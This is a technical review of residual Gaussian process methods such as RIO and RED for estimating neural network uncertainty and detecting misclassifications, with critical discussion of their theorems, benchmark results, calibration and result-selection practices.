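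*Chapter 8 Calibration and Sensitivity* describes the usual problem, in which a computer model takes the same conditions x as the field experiment, plus tuning parameters u that nobody can measure directly. For simplicity, the model is assumed to always return the same output for the same x and u. In this literature, "calibration" means finding suitable values of u, which differs from both correction and matching stated probabilities to frequencies.

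RIO replaces the simulator with a trained network and keeps that network fixed while fitting the discrepancy. This avoids a well-known difficulty in Kennedy and O'Hagan's approach, where a wrong value of u with a large discrepancy can fit the field data about as well as the right value with a small one. However, equation 6 does not account for variation between training runs, such as the same network predicting 15 instead of 12.5 for a patient when trained from a different random start.

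Regression kriging, a method from geostatistics, is just as close to RIO. Kriging is the traditional name for Gaussian process prediction when the inputs are places on a map. To map soil carbon, for example, one can fit a regression on elevation and rainfall, compute its residuals at the sampled sites and use kriging to estimate the residuals at unsampled sites. Adding these estimates to the regression's predictions gives the final map. These are the steps in equations 1, 5 and 7, with geographic distance in the kernel. Replacing the regression with a network, and the map coordinates with the network's inputs, gives a version of RIO without the output kernel. Qiu and colleagues present the composite kernel as the new element.

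The base models in these older methods usually have few adjustable parameters, so fitting them does not shrink the residuals much. A regression on elevation and rainfall, for example, has three coefficients. Qiu and colleagues used a network with about 4,800 weights and biases for a data set with eight inputs and 768 cases. They trained it on roughly 600 cases or fewer, which made the residuals small, and then fitted the GP to those residuals.

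## Why modelling residuals should help, and what the tests found

Qiu and colleagues argue that a GP used to estimate uncertainty should be fitted to a network's residuals rather than directly to the outcomes, because a GP with a standard kernel treats some of the real structure in the outcomes as noise. A network can learn part of that structure, which removes it from the residuals.

Suppose a drug's trough falls smoothly as the kidneys clear the blood faster, but also depends on a complicated interaction between weight, age and other drugs. A GP fitted to the troughs may learn the smooth trend and treat the interaction as noise. Its predictions then miss the interaction, and the larger noise variance widens its intervals. If a network has already learned most of the interaction, less of it remains in the residuals, so a GP fitted to them estimates a smaller noise variance and gives narrower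 intervals.

Suppose the outcome is y = f(x) + g(x) + ξ, where f is the part that the GP can learn, g is real structure that the GP models as noise, and ξ is true noise. Subtracting the network's prediction leaves the residual r_f(x) + r_g(x) + ξ, where r_f and r_g are the parts of f and g that the network did not learn.

### The three theorems

Theorem 5.1 compares the expected squared errors of the GP, the network and the two combined, measured against the noise-free outcome. The table gives the errors for the case where the GP cannot detect g at all. In the example, f has variance 9 and g has variance 16. The network removes half of f's variance and three quarters of g's.

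| Method | Expected squared error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| GP fitted to the outcomes | error in learning f, plus the variance of g | 1 + 16 = 17 |
| Network alone | variance of r_f, plus the variance of r_g | 4.5 + 4 = 8.5 |
| Network plus residual GP | error in learning r_f, plus the variance of r_g | 0.9 + 4 = 4.9 |

The combination's error is lower than the GP's by at least the variance that the network removed from g, which is 12 here. It is also always lower than the network's error, because the GP learns some of r_f.

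The proof needs three main assumptions. First, f is a random draw from a GP with exactly the kernel in use. Second, g is independent of f, and adding it to the training outcomes leaves the GP's predictions almost unchanged everywhere. Third, r_f is a draw from the same GP as f, with its variance multiplied by a factor above 0 and at most 1, and r_g is as undetectable as g.

The assumption about r_f is the strongest. It guarantees that the residuals contain a pattern of exactly the kind the GP can learn, and the improvement over the network follows almost immediately, but the residuals of a real network may not contain such a pattern. The proof also assumes that the noise in the residuals is independent of the network, which is false if the network was trained on the same outcomes. In the extreme case, a network that has memorised its training data leaves residuals of zero, and Qiu and colleagues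 acknowledge that the GP then cannot help.

The improvement over the GP is also conditional. A badly trained network can add false structure that makes r_g larger than g, in which case the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

To prove that undetectable functions exist, Qiu and colleagues place a second training input very close to each original one, then raise the outcome at one input of each pair and lower it by the same amount at the other. The two changes nearly cancel in a smooth GP's predictions. But a function that flips between such close inputs would also be hard for an ordinary network to learn, so experiments are needed to find out whether networks learn the structure that GPs miss.

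According to Theorem 5.2, the GP is more uncertain about networks whose residuals vary more. This is reassuring only if the training residuals resemble the errors on new cases, which they do not when the network is overfitted. The theorem is also hard to reconcile with Theorem 5.1. The proof of Theorem 5.2 relies on r_g raising the fitted noise variance, but a higher noise variance makes the GP smooth more heavily. That changes the GP's predictions, which an undetectable function by definition cannot do.

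Theorem 5.3 states that a GP with RIO's combined kernel has a lower expected error than a GP with either the input kernel or the output kernel alone. The proof assumes that the target is the sum of two functions, one drawn from a GP with the input kernel and one from a GP with the output kernel. This makes the combined kernel the true one, and no GP with a wrong kernel can do better on average, so the proof comes close to assuming its conclusion. The theorem does not cover the case where the output kernel is irrelevant and the extra hyperparameters have to be estimated from limited data.

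### Twelve regression data sets

Qiu and colleagues tested RIO on 12 data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers often use to compare machine-learning methods. The data sets range from 308 to 515,345 cases, and the tasks include predicting the strength of concrete, the quality scores of wines and the release years of songs. For 11 of them, the researchers repeated the experiment on 100 random splits into training and test cases. For the song data, which come with a fixed split, they ran it 10 times. They did not tune RIO to each data set.

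The tests compared RIO with the network alone and with a sparse GP fitted directly to the outcomes. On the four smallest data sets, they also included a neural network GP, whose kernel comes from the theory of very wide networks, and attentive neural processes, which are networks trained to predict a distribution of outcomes from a set of known cases.

RIO had a lower RMSE than the bare network on all 12 data sets. Among all the methods, including partial versions of RIO, it was best or tied for best on RMSE in 10 data sets and on NLPD in 8. Eight of the data sets show the range of results:

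| Data set | Cases | Network RMSE | Sparse GP RMSE | RIO RMSE | RIO NLPD | NLPD at constant width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 308 | 2.30 | 4.42 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 1.80 |
| Heating load | 768 | 1.03 | 2.13 | 0.70 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 6.23 | 6.87 | 5.97 | 3.24 | 3.21 |
| Airfoil noise | 1,505 | 4.82 | 3.59 | 3.07 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Red wine | 1,599 | 0.691 | 0.642 | 0.672 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
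| White wine | 4,898 | 0.721 | 0.719 | 0.704 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| Power plant | 9,568 | 4.96 | 4.36 | 4.05 | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | 4.21 | 4.68 | 4.08 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

RIO's correction lowered the RMSE by about a third on the yacht, heating and airfoil data, but by only 2–4% on the wine, concrete and protein data. On the airfoil and power plant data, the network was clearly worse than a plain sparse GP, so part of RIO's large gain there came from correcting errors that a better network would not have made.

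Qiu and colleagues counted how often the correction moved a prediction closer to the outcome. It did so for more than half of the predictions in most runs, and in every run for seven data sets. The share exceeded 80% in some runs on four data sets. Users can therefore expect the correction to make a sizeable minority of individual predictions worse.

The last column of the table tests whether RIO's stated uncertainties add anything beyond accuracy. It gives the NLPD that RIO's corrected predictions would have if every case had the same standard deviation, equal to RIO's RMSE. Qiu and colleagues do not report this figure, but for a Gaussian it is 1.42 plus the natural logarithm of the RMSE. Across all 12 data sets, RIO's actual NLPD is never more than 0.03 better than this figure. The comparison also slightly favours RIO, because taking the logarithm of an RMSE averaged over runs makes the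 figure a little too high.

In the earlier example of a ward, prediction errors have a standard deviation of 2 for stable patients and 6 for unstable ones. Giving each group its own standard deviation instead of one shared value would lower the NLPD by 0.26. RIO's published averages don't suggest a gain of that kind. Its good NLPD scores seem to come almost entirely from its more accurate predictions, and using one interval width for all cases would probably have worked about as well. A user would only have to estimate that one width from held-out data.

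On the yacht data, RIO did clearly worse than the constant width, by 0.24. The squared RMSE was 2.1 but the fitted noise variance was only 0.82, which suggests overconfidence. This is the smallest data set, and the network had about 4,700 weights and biases, so it could easily have fitted its training cases too closely. An experiment with random forests, which average many decision trees, supports this explanation. Qiu and colleagues required at least ten training cases in each leaf of a tree, which makes it hard for the forest to memorise single cases. With these forests, RIO had an RMSE of 0.80 on the yacht data, and its NLPD was 1.18, slightly better than the 1.20 for a constant width.

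The neural network GP had an NLPD above 30 on all four data sets where it was run, but this comparison is not very informative because Qiu and colleagues had fixed the method's noise variance at 0.01, which was bound to make it overconfident. A more informative comparison is with attentive neural processes, which had a better NLPD than RIO on the yacht data, 1.79 against 2.04, even though their RMSE was five times as high. The researchers attribute this to the method's high uncertainty estimates where its errors were large. RIO's variance cannot adjust to the size of nearby residuals in this way.

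### Which parts of RIO do the work

An ablation study removes or replaces parts of a method to find out which ones matter. RIO differs from an ordinary sparse GP in two ways, because it predicts residuals instead of outcomes and adds the output kernel. Qiu and colleagues tried every combination of target and kernel. On the yacht data, where the bare network had an RMSE of 2.30, the results were:

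| Target of the GP | Input kernel | Output kernel | Both kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 4.42 | 1.86 | 1.58 |
| Residuals | 2.03 | 1.88 | 1.46 |

Switching from outcomes to residuals more than halves the error when the GP has only the input kernel. The choice of target matters much less once the GP also has the output kernel. This makes sense because a GP that takes the network's prediction as an input can learn that the outcome is usually close to it, and so gets most of the benefit of subtracting the prediction.

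The output kernel mattered most on the CT data, where the task is to locate a scan slice along the body from 384 image features. A residual GP with only the input kernel learned almost nothing and left most of the network's predictions unchanged, with an RMSE of 1.17. Adding the output kernel lowered the RMSE to 0.88. A GP with both kernels, fitted to the outcomes instead of the residuals, reached 0.91, so predicting residuals contributed little on this dataset.

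Predicting residuals makes the method more stable. On the power plant data, RIO's RMSE was 4.05 with a standard deviation of 0.13 across runs, while the GP with both kernels fitted to the outcomes had an RMSE of 4.56 with a standard deviation of 1.00. If a residual GP learns nothing, it predicts a residual of zero and leaves the network's prediction unchanged, a fallback that a GP fitted to outcomes lacks.

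The experiments also test the argument behind Theorem 5.1. On the yacht data, the fitted noise variance was 18.56 for the plain sparse GP and 0.82 for RIO, which is consistent with the idea that the network had removed structure that the GP mistook for noise. Across the six GP variants, higher noise variances went with higher errors on 10 of the 12 data sets, but this is limited support for the argument because a model that fits poorly will usually have both.

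However, how much structure a GP treats as noise depends on its kernel. Qiu and colleagues repeated the tests with a separate length scale for each input, which lets the GP ignore irrelevant inputs. On the yacht data, the noise variance of the plain sparse GP fell from 18.56 to 0.77 and its RMSE from 4.42 to 0.91. RIO with the same kind of kernel had a higher RMSE, 1.22, and a worse NLPD. A GP could therefore model the structure without the network, which had been making up for a poor kernel. RIO with the new kernel was still best or tied on 9 of the 12 data sets for both measures.

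On both wine datasets, the residual GP had a lower error with the input kernel alone than with the combined kernel used in full RIO. This contradicts Qiu and colleagues' statement, made after presenting Theorem 5.3, that the combined kernel is "never worse than using the input kernel alone". The RMSE with only the input kernel was 0.669 on red wine and 0.699 on white, against 0.672 and 0.704 for full RIO. Both differences are statistically significant by the paper's two tests, and the NLPD was also better without the output kernel. The gap remained when the researchers allowed the optimiser ten times as many steps, so too short a search is unlikely to be the reason.

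These differences are under 1% and would not matter to most users. The 100 splits also reuse the same cases, so the runs are not independent and the tests exaggerate the certainty of small differences, including those in RIO's favour. Still, the claim is too strong as a general rule. On red wine, the plain sparse GP did better than either version, with an RMSE of 0.642 and an NLPD of 0.97, so it would have been better to discard the network there.

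### Coverage and the age-estimation test

Qiu and colleagues also measured the coverage of nominal 95%, 90% and 68% intervals on the 12 data sets, and show the results as box plots over the runs. They describe RIO's coverage as reasonable in most cases, but they discourage using coverage to compare methods, because a method that only learns the overall distribution of outcomes can have good coverage without making useful predictions.

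Their example is the plain sparse GP on the CT data. It predicted values near zero for every case and had an RMSE of about 52, while RIO's was below 1. Its noise variance was so large that its 95% and 90% intervals still contained enough outcomes.

The example supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. Coverage alone cannot rank methods, so one also needs a measure of accuracy or interval width. The coverage figures still revealed a calibration problem. The 95% intervals contained every test outcome in most runs, the 90% intervals contained slightly more than 90%, and the 68% intervals contained fewer than 68%. The NLPD cannot replace this check, because an accurate method can score well even with poorly calibrated intervals.

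Qiu and colleagues report numerical coverage results for a larger test, in which the task was to estimate people's ages from about 172,000 face photographs from the film database IMDB. They took an existing image network, left it unchanged and fitted RIO to its residuals. For the input kernel, they used features from the network's first stage instead of the raw pixels.

| Method | Mean absolute error (years) | NLPD | Coverage of 95% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Coverage of 68% interval |
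|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 7.43 | – | – | – | – |
| Sparse GP | 36.45 | 5.06 | 99% | 96% | 62% |
| RIO | 6.35 | 3.59 | 94% | 91% | 75% |

RIO reduced the average error by about 15%, and its wider intervals had nearly the right coverage. The 68% intervals contained too many outcomes, as one would expect if the errors had a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. These figures are averages over all the test photographs, so the coverage for children or very old people could be quite different.

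The sparse GP is a poor baseline in this test. Its average error was 36 years, probably because it predicted an age near zero for almost everyone, as it did with slice positions in the CT data. GPs with a prior mean of zero do this when they find no pattern in the inputs. Subtracting the average age before fitting would have prevented this and made the comparison fairer.

More importantly, Qiu and colleagues did not compare RIO with ensembles of separately trained networks or with conformal prediction. Ensembles were already well known for estimating networks' uncertainty, and the paper cites them. Its results therefore show that RIO improves on a network alone and usually on a simple GP, but not that it is the best way to add uncertainty estimates.

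A later study by other researchers did include an ensemble, but it tested a modified version of RIO on image classification. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) replaced RIO's kernel with one whose variance keeps growing with distance from the training data. The researchers set each method to accept 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar ones it wrongly accepted.

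| Images in training | Bare network | Ensemble | Modified RIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 28.2% | 23.0% | 27.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 17.8% | 11.3% | 19.1% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 38.9% | 51.0% | 46.7% |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 72.2% | 74.7% | 69.1% |

The modified RIO beat the bare network on two of the four image sets and the ensemble on two. The study's own method, which adds the same kind of kernel to a network that already has a distribution over its weights, did better than all three on every set. We can't infer much from this about RIO's regression results, because the task and the kernel were both different. But it suggests that a residual GP does not reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, even with a kernel designed for the purpose.

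### Using the network's internal features in the kernel

RIO's output kernel compares cases by a single number, the network's prediction. A network also computes many intermediate values, and these may better predict which cases will have similar errors. *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs* (Varga-Umbrich, Surana and colleagues, 2026) tested this in chemistry. MLIPs, or machine-learning interatomic potentials, are models that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them, which would otherwise require quantum calculations that take a lot of computing time.

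The researchers kept a pretrained network fixed and fitted a GP to its energy residuals. They compared six kernels. Two used the network's hidden activations, one with pretrained weights and one with random weights. Another two used the neural tangent kernel (NTK), again one with each kind of weights. The NTK treats two structures as similar if changing the network's weights would affect their predicted energies in similar ways. The last two used fixed chemical descriptions. SOAP summarises the positions of neighbouring atoms, and Morgan fingerprints record the fragments that a molecule contains.

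| Kernel | NLPD | ENCE | Coverage of 90% interval | RMSE (meV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, pretrained | −1.68 | 0.24 | 88% | 45 |
| Activations, random | 0.14 | 0.80 | 64% | 156 |
| NTK, pretrained | −1.44 | 0.34 | 86% | 55 |
| NTK, random | −0.92 | 0.29 | 79% | 89 |
| SOAP | 0.84 | 0.74 | 74% | 352 |
| Morgan fingerprints | 2.74 | 1.57 | 75% | 254 |

The pretrained activations were best on all four of these measures, though the pretrained NTK had a slightly lower expected calibration error (0.020 against 0.028). With activations, using pretrained rather than random weights cut the RMSE by more than two thirds and raised the coverage from 64% to 88%. The two versions have the same architecture and differ only in their weights, so what the network had learned helped the GP to recognise structures with similar errors.

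This residual GP had an advantage over most of those in the RIO tests. The network had been pretrained on other data and stayed fixed, so its residuals were errors on structures it had not been trained on and were not artificially small.

However, the test set had only 175 structures, from the same five chemical reactions as the training structures. With so few structures, an observed coverage of 88% is compatible with a true coverage of 90%, but the results do not show how well the GP would do on a new reaction. Varga-Umbrich and colleagues describe the residual GP as a diagnostic of the network's features rather than a complete uncertainty model, partly because their kernel compares whole structures, although energy depends on the surroundings of each atom.

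They also used the kernels to decide which structures to send for quantum calculation. In tests on three larger collections, choosing structures with the NTK took 38% fewer rounds on average than random choice to reach the same energy RMSE. The selection rule in these tests also favoured large groups of structures with few labelled neighbours, because choosing only by highest GP variance can select too many isolated outliers.

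### Training the network and the Gaussian process together

RIO trains the network before fitting the GP. Two years before RIO, Iwata and Ghahramani (2017) proposed training both at once in *Improving Output Uncertainty Estimation and Generalization in Deep Learning*. They use the network as the GP's mean function and adjust the network's weights and the kernel's hyperparameters together to maximise a lower bound on the marginal likelihood.

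Joint training changes which errors are penalised most. In the earlier example with two neighbouring training cases, residuals of +2 and +2 were far more probable under the smooth kernel setting than residuals of +2 and −2. Ordinary training penalises both pairs equally because their total squared error is the same. Joint training penalises the second pair more, so the network tends to leave smooth, shared errors, which the GP can correct. However, the method can then no longer be added to a finished network.

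Iwata and Ghahramani tested the idea on two sets of North American climate records, predicting one variable from the others at new locations. They report the average test log likelihood, which is the NLPD with its sign reversed, so higher is better. On the first set, with 20% of locations held out, joint training scored 1.52, the network alone 1.19 and the GP alone 0.96. With 80% held out, the scores in the same order were 0.82, 0.47 and 0.75. Joint training also had the best average on the second set, but its lead over the network was as small as 0.04. The networks were weak baselines because they had only five hidden units and gave every case the same interval width.

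Macali, Soimoiris and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Neural Networks with Gaussian Processes for Robust and Interpretable Prediction*, got a less favourable result. They predicted how a system of two masses, springs and dampers responds to vibration at different frequencies, using 100 simulated samples that differed only in stiffness. Joint training cut the network's mean squared error from about 24 to between 11 and 12, but a plain GP did equally well. On a compressed version of the signals, the GP also explained clearly more of the variance (R²), with scores of 0.61 and 0.59 for the two parts of the signal, compared with 0.48 and 0.35 for joint training and 0.20 and 0.11 for the network.

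This fits the reasoning behind Theorem 5.1, in which a network helps only if it learns structure that the GP would miss. With a single varying quantity and a smooth response, there may have been little such structure to learn. Macali and colleagues describe the joint model's uncertainty estimates as well calibrated, but they support this with plots and report no coverage or other calibration score. Neither they nor Iwata and Ghahramani compared joint training with fitting a residual GP to a finished network, so their results do not show whether joint training is worth the extra effort.

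## Checking a classifier's answers with a residual model

A residual model can also check a classifier, a network that picks a category instead of predicting a number. A classifier has no ordinary residual, because categories such as "benign" and "malignant" can't be subtracted from each other. But most classifiers use a final step called softmax to give each category a probability, then pick the category with the highest one. In *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (2022), Qiu and Miikkulainen use that highest probability to construct a residual, in a method called RED (Residual-based Error Detection).

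### Turning right and wrong answers into residuals

RED gives each training case a target of 1 if the network's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The residual is this target minus the network's highest class probability. If the network assigned a probability of 0.9 to a wrong answer, the residual is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. If the same answer had been right, the residual would be 1 − 0.9 = +0.1.

A GP then learns to predict these residuals, as in RIO. The input kernel compares the inputs of two cases, and the output kernel compares their full lists of class probabilities instead of a single prediction. The GP's training data include the network's validation set, which determines when training stops but does not adjust the weights, so residuals on these cases are less likely to be too small.

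For a new case, RED adds the GP's estimated residual to the network's highest class probability. The sum is a score for how likely the answer is to be right, and the GP also returns a variance for that score. RED does not change the network's answer, so it cannot make the classifier more accurate. It can only help someone choose which answers to check.

Suppose the network gives its answer a probability of 0.9 in each of three new cases. The two kernels have a combined signal variance of 0.1, and the noise variance is 0.2. Two of the cases each match ten training cases in both input and class probabilities, and the third matches none.

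| Similar training cases | Average residual | Corrected score | Variance of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, all answered correctly | +0.1 | 0.98 | 0.017 |
| Ten, six answered correctly | −0.3 | 0.65 | 0.017 |
| None | – | 0.90 | 0.100 |

The score correctly ranks the second case as the riskiest, given the network's record on similar cases. As in RIO, the variance does not depend on the nearby residuals, so it is the same in the first two rows. A low variance therefore means that data support the score, but the answer may still be very likely to be wrong.

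In the third row, the GP has no information about the input, so the score stays at 0.9. Qiu and Miikkulainen present this fallback as a safety feature and write that there is "almost no risk" in adding RED to a classifier. But networks are often overconfident about unfamiliar inputs, and the fallback keeps that overconfidence. Someone who looks only at the score would check the second case before the third, although only the network's own output supports the third case's 0.9.

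### Ranking errors and calibrating probabilities

In a sense, the score estimates a probability. If answers with a stated probability of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, their residuals average 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The average residual therefore measures how far the stated probability is from the fraction of answers that are right.

A Gaussian process (GP) assumes Gaussian outcomes, which have no upper or lower limit, but the target can only be 0 or 1. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to a group of correct answers, and the GP learns to add 0.15. If the GP adds the same amount for a similar input where the network's probability is 0.95, the score is 1.10. In Qiu and Miikkulainen's plots for three data sets, the score axis runs to 1.2 or 1.4. Capping the scores at 1 would remove the values above 1 but would not calibrate the rest.

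This doesn't matter if the scores only have to rank answers by risk. The usual measure of such a ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

A classifier can rank its errors perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose it gives 90 right answers a probability of 0.99 and ten wrong ones a probability of 0.97. Its AUROC is 1, but 0.97 is far too high for answers that are all wrong. Giving all 100 answers a probability of 0.90 would be perfectly calibrated on average, but the AUROC would be 0.5. Real networks can come fairly close to combining good ranking with poor calibration. The image classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026) had an average highest class probability of 0.981 on a set of 1,000 images but classified only 92.4% of them correctly.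 Despite this overconfidence, simple scores based on its class probabilities reached an AUROC of about 0.92 on test images.

Methods for calibrating classifiers often leave the ranking of answers by probability almost unchanged. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides the logits (the inputs to the softmax) by a constant fitted to held-out data. With two classes, this cannot change which of two answers has the higher probability, but with more classes it occasionally can. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives an example in which one image has class probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and another has 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22. A temperature of 0.5 raises the highest probabilities to 0.70 and 0.75, which reverses their order.

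### How well RED detects errors

Qiu and Miikkulainen compared RED with seven alternatives on 125 UCI data sets. For each data set, they trained a small network on ten random splits of the data, and all eight methods scored the same network's answers. The ranks below run from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). The last column counts the data sets on which RED's AUROC was significantly better, not significantly different or significantly worse.

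| Method | Basis of the score | Mean rank on AUROC | RED better / no clear difference / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED | Highest class probability plus estimated residual | 1.65 | – |
| Highest class probability | Network's own output | 2.80 | 61 / 60 / 1 |
| Entropy | Spread of probability over all classes | 3.26 | 52 / 69 / 1 |
| Trust Score | Agreement with a nearest-neighbour classifier | 3.76 | 59 / 37 / 17 |
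| Introspection-Net | Second network that predicts right or wrong | 5.71 | 101 / 21 / 0 |
| ConfidNet | Second network that predicts the true class's probability | 5.97 | 109 / 13 / 0 |
| Sparse GP | GP that predicts right or wrong from the inputs | 6.24 | 102 / 19 / 1 |
| DNGO | Bayesian linear regression on the logits | 6.57 | 98 / 11 / 0 |

The two simplest scores came second and third, ahead of every method that learns to predict errors from scratch. Introspection-Net and ConfidNet are the classification counterparts of error predictors in regression. They have no initial estimate to build on and may have only a handful of errors to learn from, whereas RED starts from the highest class probability and learns only how to adjust it.

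RED's improvements varied in size, which a mean rank does not show. On about half of the data sets, its AUROC did not differ significantly from that of the highest class probability. Its lead was clearer on average precision, the share of flagged answers that are real errors, averaged over different thresholds for flagging. By that measure, RED was significantly better on 87 data sets and worse on none. It raised average precision from 0.39 to 0.56 on an industrial data set about annealing steel, but only from 0.411 to 0.419 on the much larger "adult" census data.

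A more serious problem is how the researchers chose RED's results. According to the appendix to the 2020 preprint of *Detecting Misclassification Errors*, they fitted RED 20 times in each run, from different random starting values, and reported the average of the three fits that did best on the measure in question. They had found signs in the training data that helped to pick good fits, but did not use them for the published figures. A user without labels for the new cases could not select fits in this way. If the results of the 20 fits followed a Gaussian curve, the average of the best three would be about 1.5 standard deviations above a typical fit. The highest class probability is the same for all 20 fits, so its results involve no such selection.

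This selection also weakens the claim that RED is almost never worse than the highest class probability, because fits that made the ranking worse would rarely be among the best three. The results still show that good RED fits exist for most data sets, but they don't show how well a single fit would do.

The same procedure applies to the two vision tasks, sorting small photographs into 10 classes (CIFAR-10) or 100 classes (CIFAR-100). Qiu and Miikkulainen trained two kinds of network on the first task and one on the second. The figures are average precision in detecting errors:

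| Method | CIFAR-10, VGG16 network | CIFAR-10, wide residual network | CIFAR-100, VGG19 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED | 49.9% | 52.5% | 73.4% |
| Trust Score | 48.8% | 51.2% | 72.6% |
| Entropy | 47.9% | 48.1% | 73.0% |
| Highest class probability | 47.1% | 48.8% | 71.8% |

RED gains between 1.6 and 3.8 percentage points over the highest class probability, and at most 1.4 over the best alternative. In these tests, its input kernel compared the network's logits rather than the images, so RED used no information about an image beyond the network's output.

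Later studies of misclassification detection do not report results for RED, but they confirm that simple scores are hard to beat. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether an answer is more trustworthy if it stays the same after small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur. In 201 evaluations, this check was worse than the highest class probability at detecting errors on ordinary images in every family of models. For one family, convolutional networks with frozen weights, it lowered the AUROC by 0.057 and took 8 to 15 times as much computing. The check did add information when noise had corrupted the images.

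Combining a simple score with a second signal, as RED does, has had mixed results. In *ShiftGuard*, adding a measure of how far an image's features lie from familiar ones made error detection worse. Shin and Kim (2026) had more success in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. They measured how unusual an image's features are for the class the network chose, after removing the directions that mainly separate the classes. They combined this with the highest class probability, using one weight chosen on ordinary validation images. The AUROC improved or stayed the same in 379 of 385 combinations of network and altered or unusual test images, and the largest loss was 0.0002.

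But the gains were small where the highest class probability already ranked answers well. Of two networks with the same architecture, the one with the poorer original ranking gained 0.42 percentage points in AUROC, and the other gained 0.08. It therefore makes sense to test first how well the highest class probability ranks answers on held-out data, and to add RED or a similar method only if a single fit, chosen without the test labels, clearly improves the ranking.

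### Unfamiliar and manipulated inputs

A classifier can be right about an unfamiliar input, and a familiar input can be hard to classify. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds a third property, how reproducible a detector's verdict is. Ranking the paper's scores by how well they found wrong answers almost exactly reversed their ranking by reproducibility, so a score that does well on one property can do badly on another. RED has separate outputs for detecting wrong answers (the score) and unfamiliar inputs (the variance).

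Qiu and Miikkulainen tested RED's variance on out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. For the UCI data sets, they drew every feature of these inputs independently from a standard Gaussian. The variance identified them significantly better than the highest class probability on 101 of the 125 data sets and significantly worse on 9. They also mixed the CIFAR-10 test images with an equal number of house-number photographs. The average precision was 86.3% with the variance and 83.0% with the highest class probability, compared with 50% for random guessing.

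Independent random features are an easy test in one respect, because real features tend to be related, as height and weight are, and random draws ignore those relations. A patient from a new hospital would have a plausible combination of features, which might be close to the GP's training cases even if the network's answers were much less reliable for such patients.

To simulate adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly to make a network fail, the researchers copied the inputs of correctly classified training cases and assigned each copy a wrong class with probability 1. They did not attack a network. The highest class probability could not detect these copies, because it was at its maximum for every one. RED's variance did better on 122 of the 125 data sets.

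These copies stand out because of the kernel. Suppose two training cases are far apart in both input and output, and the hyperparameters are those of the earlier worked example for RIO. A new case identical to the first has a variance of 0.4. One that combines the input of the first with the output of the second has a variance of 1.2, because no training case pairs the two. In a real attack, the input also changes and the network itself computes the wrong output, so the mismatch may be less obvious. Kalita and Singh tested their check on real attacks, and it detected many of them. An attacker who took the check into account could evade it, though far fewer of the attacks then succeeded.

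### Adding features from every layer

RED was designed to detect errors, but its residual can also be used to calibrate a classifier's probabilities. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, keep RED's residual but change what the GP compares. Each training case enters the GP once for every layer of the network, with that layer's features, the highest class probability and the layer's number. Their preferred kernel adds three parts, which compare the features, the probabilities and the layers. This lets the GP use information from the whole network, so the user does not have to guess which layer is most useful.

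They tested it on radar images of ten kinds of military target, using three networks, and on simulated observations of changing objects in the sky, using a fourth. Their main measure was the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between the stated probability and the share of right answers, across groups of answers with similar stated probabilities. The ranges cover different layers and ways of summarising features.

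| Network | Test accuracy | ECE, unadjusted | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, single-layer GP | ECE, layerwise GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional | 97.9% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 0.8–1.0% | 0.8–1.4% |
| All-convolutional | 76.4% | 18.3% | 16.9% | 8.8–14.4% | 8.5–12.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 92.8% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 2.0–3.2% | 3.0–3.2% |
| Recurrent (sky data) | 30.4% | 26.8% | 22.5% | 25.6–27.2% | 15.4–17.8% |

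The layerwise GP was clearly better only on the sky data. On ResNet-18, its better version was worse than seven of the ten single-layer GPs. The large improvement on the all-convolutional network is less impressive than it looks, because that network's test accuracy had fallen from 93.3% to 76.4% in the last round of training.

The standard network had classified every training and validation case correctly. Qiu and Miikkulainen identify this as the situation where RED cannot work, because there are no errors to learn from. Every residual is then zero or positive, so the GP learns mainly to raise the network's probabilities. The lack of errors also spoiled temperature scaling. The fitted temperature dropped to 0.03, which made the network far more confident.

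On the other three networks, temperature scaling had a better negative log-likelihood, the equivalent of the NLPD for class probabilities. On the all-convolutional network it scored 1.04, against 1.25 for the unadjusted probabilities and at least 1.40 for the layerwise GP. The GP had reduced the average gap between predicted probability and accuracy but worsened the log-likelihood, which also penalises confident errors. Lee and Kim prefer the ECE because the log-likelihood depends on both calibration and accuracy, but here all methods had the same accuracy.

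Their results don't show whether the extra features help to find wrong answers, since they report no AUROC or other measure of ranking. The sky data would be a demanding test, because some test objects belong to classes missing from the training data, and the network is wrong whenever it assigns them a known class. With all five layers in the GP, the adjustment increased the largest gap between stated probability and accuracy in any group of answers from 78 to 99 percentage points.

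## Which residuals to learn from, and predicting the size of the error

A residual model for a classifier has little to learn from if the network answered every training case correctly. Regression networks rarely fit their training cases perfectly, but they usually fit them better than new ones, so a model of the training residuals underestimates future errors.

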